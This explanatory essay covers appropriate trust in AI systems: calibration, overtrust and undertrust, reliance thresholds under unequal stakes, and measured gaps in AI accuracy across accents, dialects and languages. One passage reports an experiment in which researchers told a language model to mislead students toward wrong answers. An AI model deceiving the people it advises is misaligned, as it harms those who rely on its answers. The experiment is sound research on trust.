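# Why appropriate trust in AI systems may differ across communities

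## What is appropriate trust in an AI system?

Trust in artificial intelligence is the attitude people take when they let an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, affect something they care about and expect this to go well. Doctors consult AI systems about patients, banks use them to screen loan applicants, and police forces and employers also use them. People suffer from a bad system's mistakes when they trust it too readily, and miss the benefits of a good one when they refuse to use it. Researchers in psychology, engineering and philosophy therefore mostly ask whether people trust these systems the right amount, and only secondarily how to increase trust.

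Judging whether trust is appropriate requires a standard, usually the system's accuracy. But an AI system can be accurate on average and much less accurate for some of the people it serves or judges. If members of a group that gets worse results also trust the system less than everyone else does, whether they are mistaken depends on whether their trust is compared with the system's average performance over the whole population or with its performance for people like them. What a group believes about a system is also different from what it would be right to believe and what it would be right to do. A patient can wrongly believe that a diagnostic tool is unreliable and still have good reason to want a second opinion.

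### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier initially defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". On this account, to trust someone is to leave something you value where they could damage it, and to be confident that they won't.

Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Her example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. The neighbours may have to keep shopping there, and they may count on the new security guard to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. They rely on the shop without trusting it. Similarly, the philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics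 and Epistemology of Trust* notes that people also depend on chairs and the weather, though most philosophers think this isn't trust.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or submitting to its decision, with or without trust. For example, a woman who thinks the welfare office's software is rigged against her still files her claim because she has nowhere else to apply.

Baier's definition must be extended to cover AI systems, because software has no good or ill will, although the people who build, buy and run it do. Trust in an AI system therefore means accepting vulnerability to a system or an institution in the expectation that it will perform well or act properly. Trustworthiness means the qualities of the system and its operator that make such trust well placed, regardless of how anyone feels about them. More trust is not always better. Baier pointed out that exploitation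 and conspiracy also thrive on trust, and that breaking it up can be morally right.

### Calibration

Accidents led engineers to study appropriate trust in automation. Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation* (2004), begins with pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. After the ship's automated navigation failed, the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills instead rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

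Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent use. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

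Trust calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it actually is. Lee and See drew it as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to use the machine where they shouldn't. Lee and See called the area below it distrust, though later writers usually call it undertrust, and it leads people not to use a capable machine.

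They added two refinements that later experiments often leave out. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between better and worse machines. A person who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or situation. A pilot might have good grounds to trust an autopilot at cruising altitude but much weaker grounds in a storm, and a single overall level of trust would fit neither situation.

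### How experiments measure it

In the standard experiment, researchers fix how accurate an adviser is, give people a series of decisions to make with its help, and record how often they follow its advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discuss five of them with a language model. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of, so following it was always a mistake. The model's record made a clear difference only among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation. They followed a model with a good record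 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Among students who weren't told, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap small enough to be chance.

A rate of following advice does not, however, show whether people followed the right advice. For that, researchers sort the cases by whether the system was correct, and count good advice rejected and bad advice accepted. Imagine someone who makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions with help from a system that is right in 75 of them, and whose choices fall out like this:

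| | Person followed the advice | Person overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (75) | 60 | 15 (undertrust) |
| Advice was wrong (25) | 15 (overtrust) | 10 |

This imaginary person accepts 15 of the system's 25 wrong answers and rejects 15 of its 75 right ones. He follows the advice 75% of the time, which equals the system's accuracy and can look like perfect calibration, but he is right in only 70 cases. He would have been right in 75 if he had always followed the advice.

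People can also rely more on an AI system without getting better at telling when its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. The system used each car's photographs and specifications, and some participants could see the advice based on each source as well as the overall advice. When they saw that the two sources agreed, they followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had designed the study so that the system was no more accurate in those cases than when the sources conflicted.

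Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. About half compare only the advice with the person's final decision. Roughly as many also record the person's own answer before showing the advice. When the two disagree, these experiments check whether people who were wrong switch to correct advice and whether people who were right reject incorrect advice. This is a more demanding test because agreeing with the AI reveals nothing about trust if the person had already reached the same answer.

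How much people say they trust an AI system is a poor guide to how they behave with it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used both a questionnaire and a record of behaviour with 300 participants, and found only a weak correlation between the two. A survey in which one group reports less trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that the group uses AI less.

### Two ways of being wrong

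When a system gives yes-or-no judgements, a single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether its mistakes are false positives, where it flags something it should have left alone, or false negatives, where it misses something it should have caught. For example, a bank's software for spotting stolen cards might block your card while you are buying groceries, which is a false positive, or let a thief spend your money, which is a false negative.

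A fraud filter's mistakes affect different people. A false positive leaves a customer unable to complete a purchase, while a false negative may cost the bank a refund. Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of error. If ten purchases in a thousand are fraudulent, a filter that never blocks anything is useless but still 99% accurate. A useful description of the filter's reliability therefore has to specify the kind of error and who bears it.

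### Whose trust, and trust in what

Many people affected by an AI system cannot turn down its advice, as the pilots and the undergraduates could. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, sorted the literature by who does the trusting and found that most of it concerns users, who knowingly work with a system to get something done. They distinguished users from subjects, who are affected by the system's recommendations and cannot stop using it, and from controllers, who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, give a medical example in which the doctor is the user and the patient is the subject of the decision.

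In policing, the user might be a detective looking at a suggested match for a photograph, the subject is the person whose face came up, and the operator is the official who bought the system, sets the rules for it and answers for the results. The detective needs to know whether this match is right. The subject needs to know how often the system picks out innocent people like her, and whether anyone will listen if it has wrongly picked her out. The official is responsible for the whole caseload, so an average is a natural figure to use.

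The usual measure of trust also works poorly for the person being judged. Experimenters infer trust from whether people take advice, but she is given none. She submits to the decision, which is better evidence of her position than of her attitude. Sometimes she can withdraw, as when a patient who doubts a doctor's AI-based recommendation changes clinics. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people who develop AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, and found that trust in the systems depended more on the other people involved than on the systems' features. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common that is, but it is what we would expect from Baier's account.

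Trusting an AI system can mean expecting it to do its job (trust in competence) or expecting whoever runs it to mean well by you (trust in motives). Lee and See included both when they listed performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers made it) as grounds for trust. They also warned that showing people a system is reliable may not win them over if their worries about its purpose go unanswered.

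One person interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of language models in benefits systems, feared that an AI system would be more likely to deny people. Another valued dealing with a human official who would "give you an ear". A lower error rate would not necessarily reassure either of them, since an agency determined to reduce the number of people receiving benefits could use very accurate software to do it.

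People also find it hard to tell from repeated bad advice which kind of trust to withdraw. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students who had dealt with a consistently wrong model to rate two explanations on a seven-point scale. The students gave 5.7 to the explanation that the model had made errors and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had told it to mislead them. The researchers had told it to mislead them, but the students, who knew the advice was bad, could not tell whether the cause was incompetence or intent.

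### One accuracy figure for everyone

The experiment by Spillner and colleagues illustrates how the method relies on a single population. Participants imagined working in a student support office and predicted which students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI system. Everyone saw the same fifteen students. The researchers randomly chose which answers the system would get wrong. It made four errors, for an accuracy of 73%.

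Using one accuracy figure is fair in that experiment because all 300 participants received the same advice about the same cases. The advice was 73% accurate for each of them, and rejecting a correct prediction counted as undertrust for everyone. Mishra and colleagues could judge every participant against 75% for the same reason. Keeping accuracy constant is good design for comparing explanations or screen layouts.

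The study did not test a system that is systematically worse for one type of student, because the researchers distributed the errors at random. The errors also did not affect the participants. Although 108 of them were students, the students whose prospects the system misjudged came from a Portuguese dataset. Experiments in this field often lack real stakes. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated system.

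Outside the laboratory, the equivalent of the 73% is the average accuracy that a developer or agency reports. Anyone who applies the method by habit will compare everyone's trust with that average and classify people who trust the system less as undertrusting it. This classification is sound only if the average holds for those people. Where accuracy varies with the group being judged, there is a case for comparing each group's trust with the system's accuracy for that group.

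### An operator's idea of trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the limits of calibration research to its origins. The research initially focused on helping operators of automated systems in work and industrial settings decide when to rely on their tools. Researchers have since applied the same framework to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, financial investment and advice from language models. Benk and Sokol argue that they did so without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

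Calibration is an adequate test of appropriate trust only under several conditions. Somebody must be able to say which answers are correct. The standard must stay the same while the person uses the system, although an AI adviser may change what its user wants. The goals and options must also be settled before the advice arrives. In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool's answer was well calibrated, but distance was a poor basis for his decision.

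Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems with known options and checkable answers, but object to its use as a general account of deciding with AI. Many problems fit that description, such as whether two photographs show the same person or whether a purchase was fraudulent. The critique applies more strongly to questions like who deserves a loan or a place on a support scheme, where people disagree about what a correct decision would be.

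The industrial origins of trust research also matter in a way that Benk and Sokol do not develop. A pilot and an autopilot share the purpose of landing the aircraft safely, but software that screens benefits claims may serve a purpose that the claimant does not share. An experiment that varies only the software's accuracy cannot detect this difference.

Relying on a single average of a system's performance is more a habit of experimenters than a requirement of the theory. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes calibration as whether trust tracks a system's actual capability under the conditions its users encounter, and those conditions can include who the system is judging. Lee and See's idea of specificity already suggested this in 2004. Giving up the comparison between trust and performance altogether would also harm the groups whose poor results the average hides, because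 they could no longer use the system's error rate for them to show that their distrust is correct.

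## How can the right level of trust differ between groups using the same system?

Two groups can use the same AI system and both be right to trust or rely on it to different degrees. If the system makes more mistakes with one group, that group should consider it less reliable for their own use. If it makes mistakes equally often with both groups but each mistake does more damage to one of them, both should consider it equally reliable, but they may still be right to rely on it to different degrees.

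### One average for two error rates

Suppose an app tells people whether they qualify for a tax credit. Nine in ten users (group A) have worked in one country all their lives, and the app gives them the right answer 96% of the time. The other tenth (group B) have recently moved from abroad. The app handles foreign income badly, so it is right for them only 76% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76%, or 94%, and the tax office displays this figure on the app's home page.

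If every user believes the figure, group A underestimates the app's accuracy by 2 percentage points and group B overestimates it by 18. Because group A is nine times as large, these errors cancel exactly, and a researcher who compares average trust with average accuracy finds a calibration error of zero. Now suppose the members of group B learn from experience that the app is right about three times in four. Their trust has become more accurate, but by the population-wide standard, which compares everybody's trust with the app's overall accuracy, they now undertrust it by 18 points. The group-specific standard correctly identifies their earlier belief as the mistake because it compares their trust with the app's accuracy for people like them.

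The same problem arises in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she gives a 60% chance of rain. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that this guarantee holds only on average over the whole population. In their example, a tool that predicts patients' risk of a disease could be well calibrated across all patients but wrong for the few with a particular medical history, and they would not trust it to make decisions about those patients. They also note that a forecaster who always gives the long-run average counts as perfectly calibrated, although her forecasts never distinguish one day from another. Expecting 94% accuracy for every user of the tax app is the same kind of forecast.

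Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of software that detects faked videos, measures the shortfall by subtracting the overall calibration error from the error in the worst subgroup. For the tax app, the shortfall is 18 points when every user expects 94%.

The average is still useful to someone responsible for all the users. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a way to calibrate medical and other predictions. It describes its guarantee as one that a developer gives to a medical provider who treats many patients, and warns against reading it as a promise about any single prediction. The tax office can likewise use the 94% to estimate how many wrong answers it will have to correct next year, but a member of group B cannot use it to decide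 whether to believe the answer on her screen.

### Comparing the system with the alternative

Whether 76% is good enough depends on what else people could use. Suppose that anyone can see a free adviser instead, and that the adviser is right 85% of the time for both groups. For every 1,000 people, the number of wrong answers would be:

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
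| All use the app | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| All see the adviser | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| A uses the app, B sees the adviser | 36 | 15 | 51 |

Group A should rely on the app and group B should not. If everyone went by the app's average accuracy, both groups would use it, since 94% is better than 85%. Group B would then get nine more wrong answers per hundred people than it needed to, and group A would lose nothing.

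Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this kind of comparison to assess reliance. Their baseline is the better of two strategies, always following the AI or always following the human. They also distinguish people who misjudge how likely the AI is to be right from people who judge this correctly but still choose badly. Accuracy figures may help the first group, while the second may need better incentives or a clearer display. They measure mistakes by how much they worsen the outcome, so picking the wrong source matters little when both are about equally good.

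By this measure, people can misjudge an app badly without being harmed. If the adviser were right only 70% of the time for group B, its members could overtrust the app by 18 points and still be right to use it. Their heavy use of the app would not be evidence that it served them well. Similarly, an agency can make people rely more on its app by closing its advice offices, without improving the app.

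There is some evidence that people adjust how much they rely on a system when they learn how accurate it is. In an experiment on detecting lies, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that participants relied less on an AI adviser after learning that it was less accurate than they had expected, but did not change their behaviour when the figure matched their expectations. This suggests that group B's members would behave differently if the home page gave them 76% instead of 94%, although the experiment did not give different groups different figures.

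### Equal accuracy and unequal losses

Now suppose the app is right 94% of the time for everyone. Everyone then has reason to expect the same accuracy, but a wrong answer may still harm some people far more than others.

Call the benefit of a correct answer G, the loss from a wrong one L, and the app's accuracy p. Someone who follows the app gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. If she can leave things as they are at no cost, following the app is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging this gives a reliance threshold:

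p > L / (G + L)

Suppose two users both know that the app is right 94% of the time. A correct answer is worth €100 to each of them, while a wrong one leads them to claim money that they later have to repay with a penalty. The first user has savings, and a mistake costs him €400. He benefits on average if the app is right more than 80% of the time (400/500), so he should use it, and he gains an average of €70 each time he does (€94 − €24). The second user is a tenant with no savings. A mistake makes her fall behind on her rent and lose her flat, which costs her €3,000. The app would have to be right more than 96.8% of the time (3,000/3,100) for her to benefit on average. She should not use it, because she would lose an average of €86 each time (€94 − €180).

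Medical researchers use the same arithmetic. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At a 20% risk, the odds are four to one against cancer, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man whose threshold was 5% would consider a missed cancer 19 times as bad. The two men could get the same test result, understand it equally well and make opposite decisions.

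Other people can also penalize someone for relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who makes her own choice, sees an AI recommendation, and switches to it if her confidence in her own choice is below a cutoff. If her evaluators can see that she relied on the AI and mark her down for it, her best cutoff is lower. She then has good reason to ignore some advice that would have made her more accurate.

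An experimenter who recorded only behavior would count this worker and the tenant as undertrusting, though both may be right about how reliable the system is. If poorer people use a system less than richer people do, it may be because errors harm them more, not because they think the system is less reliable.

### Do high stakes change what people should believe?

Some philosophers would deny that the two users of the app should believe the same thing. According to a view called pragmatic encroachment, the practical consequences of being wrong affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge, not only how to act on it. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, describes a host who has made two sandwiches that look nearly the same, one with peanut butter and one without, and remembers putting the nut-free one on the right in the fridge. Ordinarily the host would know which sandwich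 is which. Then the host learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. If the host should now hesitate to serve the sandwich on the right, and if people can properly act on what they know, then the host seems no longer to know that it is nut-free. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what to believe, reply that the host's evidence is the same and only the right action has changed.

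This dispute is mainly about knowledge and all-or-nothing belief. Given what she could lose, the tenant might not be justified in simply believing that the app is right about her, but it doesn't follow that she should lower her 94% estimate that it is right. In *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, Gao describes how people who let the stakes change their probabilities can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Suppose the tenant is 94% confident and pays €94 for a ticket worth €100 if the app is right. Her stakes then rise, her confidence drops to 80% without any new evidence, and she sells the ticket for €80, losing €14 whether or not the app is right.

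Stakes may have a more legitimate role when people have no specific information. Gao reports Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic's argument that practical considerations can then determine which starting probability is rational. A member of group B might know that the app treats foreign income differently but not how often it makes mistakes with it. If an error would ruin her, she could reasonably start from a pessimistic estimate, though she would have to revise it once somebody measured the app's accuracy for her group.

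### When there is no safe option

The reliance threshold assumes that people who decline to use a system can stay as they are. Suppose instead that the tenant has to file a claim and her only alternative to the app is the adviser, who is right 85% of the time. She would lose the same €3,000 if he were wrong. On average, she loses €86 with the app and €365 with the adviser (€85 − €450), so she should now use the app.

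More generally, if the alternative is worth V to her, she should rely on the system when p > (V + L)/(G + L). If the alternative is right with probability q and has the same benefits and losses as the system, this simplifies to p > q, so she should use whichever source is more accurate, however much she has to lose. High stakes are a reason to avoid a fairly accurate system only when people have a safer option, such as waiting, getting a second opinion or not applying.

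Recourse, meaning a practical way to contest and correct an error, makes errors less harmful. In the case where the tenant can safely decline, suppose an appeal costs her €200 in fees and lost wages but has an 80% chance of sparing her the €3,000 loss. An error then costs her €800 on average (€200 plus 20% of €3,000). Her threshold falls from 96.8% to 88.9%, and she should use the app. If appeals by people like her succeed only 20% of the time, an error costs her €2,600 on average and her threshold is 96.3%, so she should still avoid the app. An appeals process that works well for people with lawyers and badly for people without them therefore creates a difference in who should rely on the app, even if the app is equally accurate for everyone.

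These calculations require people to know roughly what they stand to gain and lose. Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about unsettled goals and options to the framework of Guo and colleagues. They cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it ridiculous to apply the theory of maximising expected payoff where people cannot know the possible outcomes. A woman who cannot foresee what a false accusation of fraud would do to her job, her tenancy and her family cannot assign a value to L. She can still see that she should demand more of the system if errors would be hard to reverse, and less if her alternatives are worse. Benk and Sokol also point out that people can deal with uncertainty in ways other than handing a decision over to an AI, such as proceeding in small steps. The tenant might claim the credit for one month before claiming it for a year.

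### Having more to lose by trusting

In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue that these differences give marginalised people legitimate reasons to distrust AI. They start from Baier's idea that trusting means accepting vulnerability. A person with money and a stable life can risk trusting a system, find out whether it deserves that trust, and adjust. Someone without these resources may rightly find the risk too great, or demand more evidence before taking it. Knowles and colleagues therefore think that people's readiness to trust depends on their circumstances and can change with them. They reject the view, which they find in Lee and See, that people differ in this readiness because of stable personality traits.

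The reliance threshold also helps explain why some groups demand more evidence. A rough estimate that the app is right about 94% of the time is enough for someone whose threshold is 80%, but someone whose threshold is 93% needs a precise estimate, because a small error could reverse the decision.

But being poor can also increase what a person has to gain. A free tax app may be worth much more to someone who would otherwise miss a credit than to someone who employs an accountant. If right and wrong answers both matter ten times as much to her, the app needs to be no more accurate before she should rely on it, because only the ratio of loss to benefit affects that threshold. Disadvantaged people should trust a system less on these grounds only if disadvantage increases their losses from errors by a larger factor than their gains from correct answers. This is plausible where an error can make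 people lose their home or their liberty, and less so for an app that recommends recipes.

Knowles and colleagues are also concerned with what institutions use AI for. They describe SyRI, an algorithm that searched Dutch government databases for people who might be committing benefits fraud. It specifically targeted deprived neighbourhoods. They ask why anyone would rationally trust a system that makes an institution better at targeting them. If a correct output harms a person, G is negative for that person, and no level of accuracy is high enough to justify their trust.

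*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises premiums accordingly. The paper argues that customers could be justified in distrusting the system even if independent agencies had certified it, partly because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk.

The argument from purpose also needs a moral premise. Better fraud detection is bad for tax cheats, but this doesn't make the software untrustworthy. When a system's correct outputs are bad for a group's members, that warrants their distrust only if the institution is also treating them unjustly, which accuracy figures cannot show. An institution might do this by searching only poor neighbourhoods for a kind of fraud that occurs everywhere.

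The reliance threshold is also of limited use to people who cannot decline a system's judgement. Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which follow from one's own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. An official who adopts an AI system takes a risk, but the people it judges face a danger. The threshold can still help them decide whether to ask for a human decision, or to oppose the system's introduction.

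Knowles and colleagues describe their account as speculative and do not estimate how common such distrust is. The reasons they give would justify distrust of AI, but are not evidence that people distrust it for those reasons.

### Is trustworthiness subjective?

The tax app's trustworthiness is objective but relative to a population and a use. Its accuracy is 96% for group A and 76% for group B, whoever measures it. Similarly, a bridge with a ten-tonne limit is safe for a car and unsafe for a loaded lorry, whatever either driver thinks. Knowles and colleagues suggest that if one person's distrust of a system can be as justified as another person's trust in it, trustworthiness must be at least partly subjective. This doesn't follow, because the system may be more accurate for one person's group than for the other's.

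The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and commitment to doing what one is trusted to do as clear conditions for trustworthiness, and both can vary between groups. The tax office might be less competent with foreign income, and it might answer complaints from citizens promptly while ignoring those from migrants. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI in software engineering, notes that a system can be trustworthy in some contexts and not in others.

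Part of the disagreement is about what "trustworthiness" means. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research from two AI ethics conferences, found that some writers use the word for an objective attribute of the trusted party, and others for the truster's perception of it. If trustworthiness is only a perception, it is subjective by definition, and nobody can be wrong about it. That would undermine Knowles and colleagues' argument that marginalised people's distrust is warranted, because distrust can be warranted only if facts about AI systems and institutions support it.

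Part of the judgement about how far to trust a system is personal. Two tenants with the same income may disagree about whether a false accusation of fraud is worse than a missed payment. An auditor can measure how often the system is wrong for each group and estimate how much money the errors cost people, but she cannot decide for them how much those errors matter. She therefore cannot certify that the system is good enough for all of them.

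### Judging a system by group

Someone in group B who doubts the app because it is wrong about 24% of people like her is relying on group statistics, but she is not stereotyping anyone, since her conclusion is about the app. Gao describes the philosopher Sarah Moss's view that when we form opinions about a person from statistics about their racial group, we are morally required to consider that they may be an exception. The person in group B may also be an exception, because the 76% is an average, and the app might work perfectly well for migrants with a single foreign employer.

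People can be divided into smaller and smaller groups. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that in the extreme case, where each group contains one person, only a predictor that gives everybody's true probability is trustworthy for all of them. No real system meets that standard, so groups need to be chosen carefully, but that isn't a reason to use the population-wide average, which is the coarsest grouping.

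### Why not just fix the system?

One could argue that the real problem is the app's handling of foreign income rather than group B's trust, and that the tax office should fix the app so that everybody could trust it equally.

The tax office should do this, but it needs figures for each group to know what to fix. Raising the app's accuracy for group B from 76% to 86% would increase the average by one point, to 95%. So would raising it for group A from 96% to about 97.1%. An office that cared only about the average would choose the cheaper improvement, but only the one for group B would make the app a better choice than the adviser for people who currently do better without the app.

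Some repairs also make a system's stated confidence more accurate without making more of its answers right. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, proved that for any collection of large enough groups there is a predictor that is approximately calibrated within all of them and only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. This protection is valuable, but an app could be calibrated for group B just by labelling every answer it gave them "76% likely to be right". Group B's members would then know to see the adviser, but the app wouldn't get any more answers right.

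If a tax office's app is less accurate for one group, members of that group still have to decide whether to believe it until the office improves it. Even if the app became equally accurate for everyone, a tenant without savings would have more reason to avoid it than someone who can afford a mistake.

### Who bears the cost of distrust?

If group B's members trust the app less, they have to queue for the adviser, check the app's answers themselves or go without the credit, while group A gets answers immediately. Advising group B to be careful therefore burdens the people the app already serves worst.

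In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about this kind of extra work. About a third of those they could classify had problems with outputs that were unreliable, poorly evidenced or irrelevant to where they lived. In this group, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Checking takes time and mobile data, which can be expensive, and it doesn't help someone whose connection keeps failing. The survey cannot show that bad outputs caused the checking, since people who check more may also notice more mistakes. Most users in both groups checked, so the difference in burden was moderate.

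Well-founded distrust also takes knowledge that not everyone has. Paaßen and colleagues note that people may need experience with the subject or the technology, or access to reports of its failures. They also note that the demand for healthy distrust can become "a burden too difficult to fulfill".

If members of a badly served group stop using a system, it may get worse for those who stay. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates this with two groups of equal size. The system is at first similarly accurate for both, but users are more likely to leave when it makes mistakes, and it keeps retraining on those who remain. When one group shrinks slightly by chance, the system adapts to the other, and more members of the smaller group leave. After 500 rounds, almost none of the smaller group's members are left. The result depends on assumptions about who leaves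 and how the system retrains, but *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives a similar feedback loop mathematically.

Average accuracy can rise while this happens. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) explains that a group contributes less to overall accuracy as it shrinks. If group B fell from 10% to 5% of the tax app's users and accuracy for them dropped from 76% to 70%, the app's average accuracy would still rise from 94% to 94.7%.

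These are good reasons to do more than tell group B to be careful, but they don't justify judging the group's trust by the average. If its members kept relying on the 94% figure, they would avoid a trip to the adviser but get nine more wrong answers per hundred people, often without finding out until the tax office asked for its money back. Whether they are right to doubt the app is a separate question from who should pay to improve it. The tax office chose to release an app that works badly for a tenth of its users, and it can afford extra advisers or manual checks more easily than group B can. To address the feedback loop, developers can use a training method described in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, which aims for low error in the worst-served group above a minimum size instead of on average.

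## How much do AI error rates differ between groups?

In real systems, the gap in error rates between groups ranges from almost nothing to more than the 20 points in the invented tax app example. The strongest language models answer science questions about as well in Lao, Khmer and similar languages as in English. In one set of recordings, speech recognition systems averaged 26 more errors per hundred words for people with a Vietnamese accent than for speakers of standard American English.

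### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In each of eight sets of recordings, it compares a standard accent, either American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. These gaps are for the worst-served accent in each set, sometimes out of more than 20, so most people with a non-standard accent face a smaller gap.

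Newer systems have not reliably closed the gap, which shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that performed best for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points, and in the other the gap grew again with the latest releases.

A new system can also be much worse for one group. On one list of sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the preceding system in the series, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. Meta built MMS to cover more languages rather than to improve English transcription. But if a company had switched its app from Whisper to MMS, Nkore speakers with good reason to trust the app would have lost that reason, while speakers of standard American English would have noticed much less change.

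The best-known earlier test is by Koenecke and colleagues (2020). According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on software for Caribbean emergency calls, they found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in the United States. Metzger and colleagues mainly chose recordings of people whose first language is not English, so their results cannot show whether that racial gap has closed.

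*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested software that transcribes individual speech sounds and found no consistent difference in error rates between men and women. But in American recordings, the error rate was highest for speakers with Latino and Asian accents.

### Language models

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight language models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written once in standard American English and once in African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the dialect versions, so it made about a third more errors in dialect (12.0% compared with 8.9%). Every model did worse in dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points overall.

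Older and smaller models had larger gaps. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested such models on questions they had answered correctly in standard English, and found that accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points on versions in Singaporean and African American English. This method exaggerates the gap because it leaves out questions that a model got wrong in standard English but might have got right in dialect.

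Between languages, the gap now depends mostly on the model. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, had professional translators put test questions into 12 Southeast Asian languages. They classed eight of these, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, as low-resource, meaning that little text in them is available for training. The results for three of the models were:

| | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource |
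|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 86.5% | 86.1% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 84.9% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (small, open) | 68.2% | 49.2% | 93.2% | 36.2% |

A Khmer speaker who asks Gemini science questions can expect nearly the same accuracy as an English speaker, but one whose school or employer runs a small free model cannot. *KatotohananQA* (2025) found a similar pattern with questions about common misconceptions. The models it tested averaged 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino, but GPT-5 did equally well in both.

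Models still do worse in low-resource languages on harder tasks. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a sequence of languages, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on sequences of low-resource ones. Translated exam questions may also miss gaps in local knowledge. *IndicParam* (2025) included questions about culture and general knowledge in low-resource Indian languages, and the best model it tested, Gemini 2.5, got 54.9% right.

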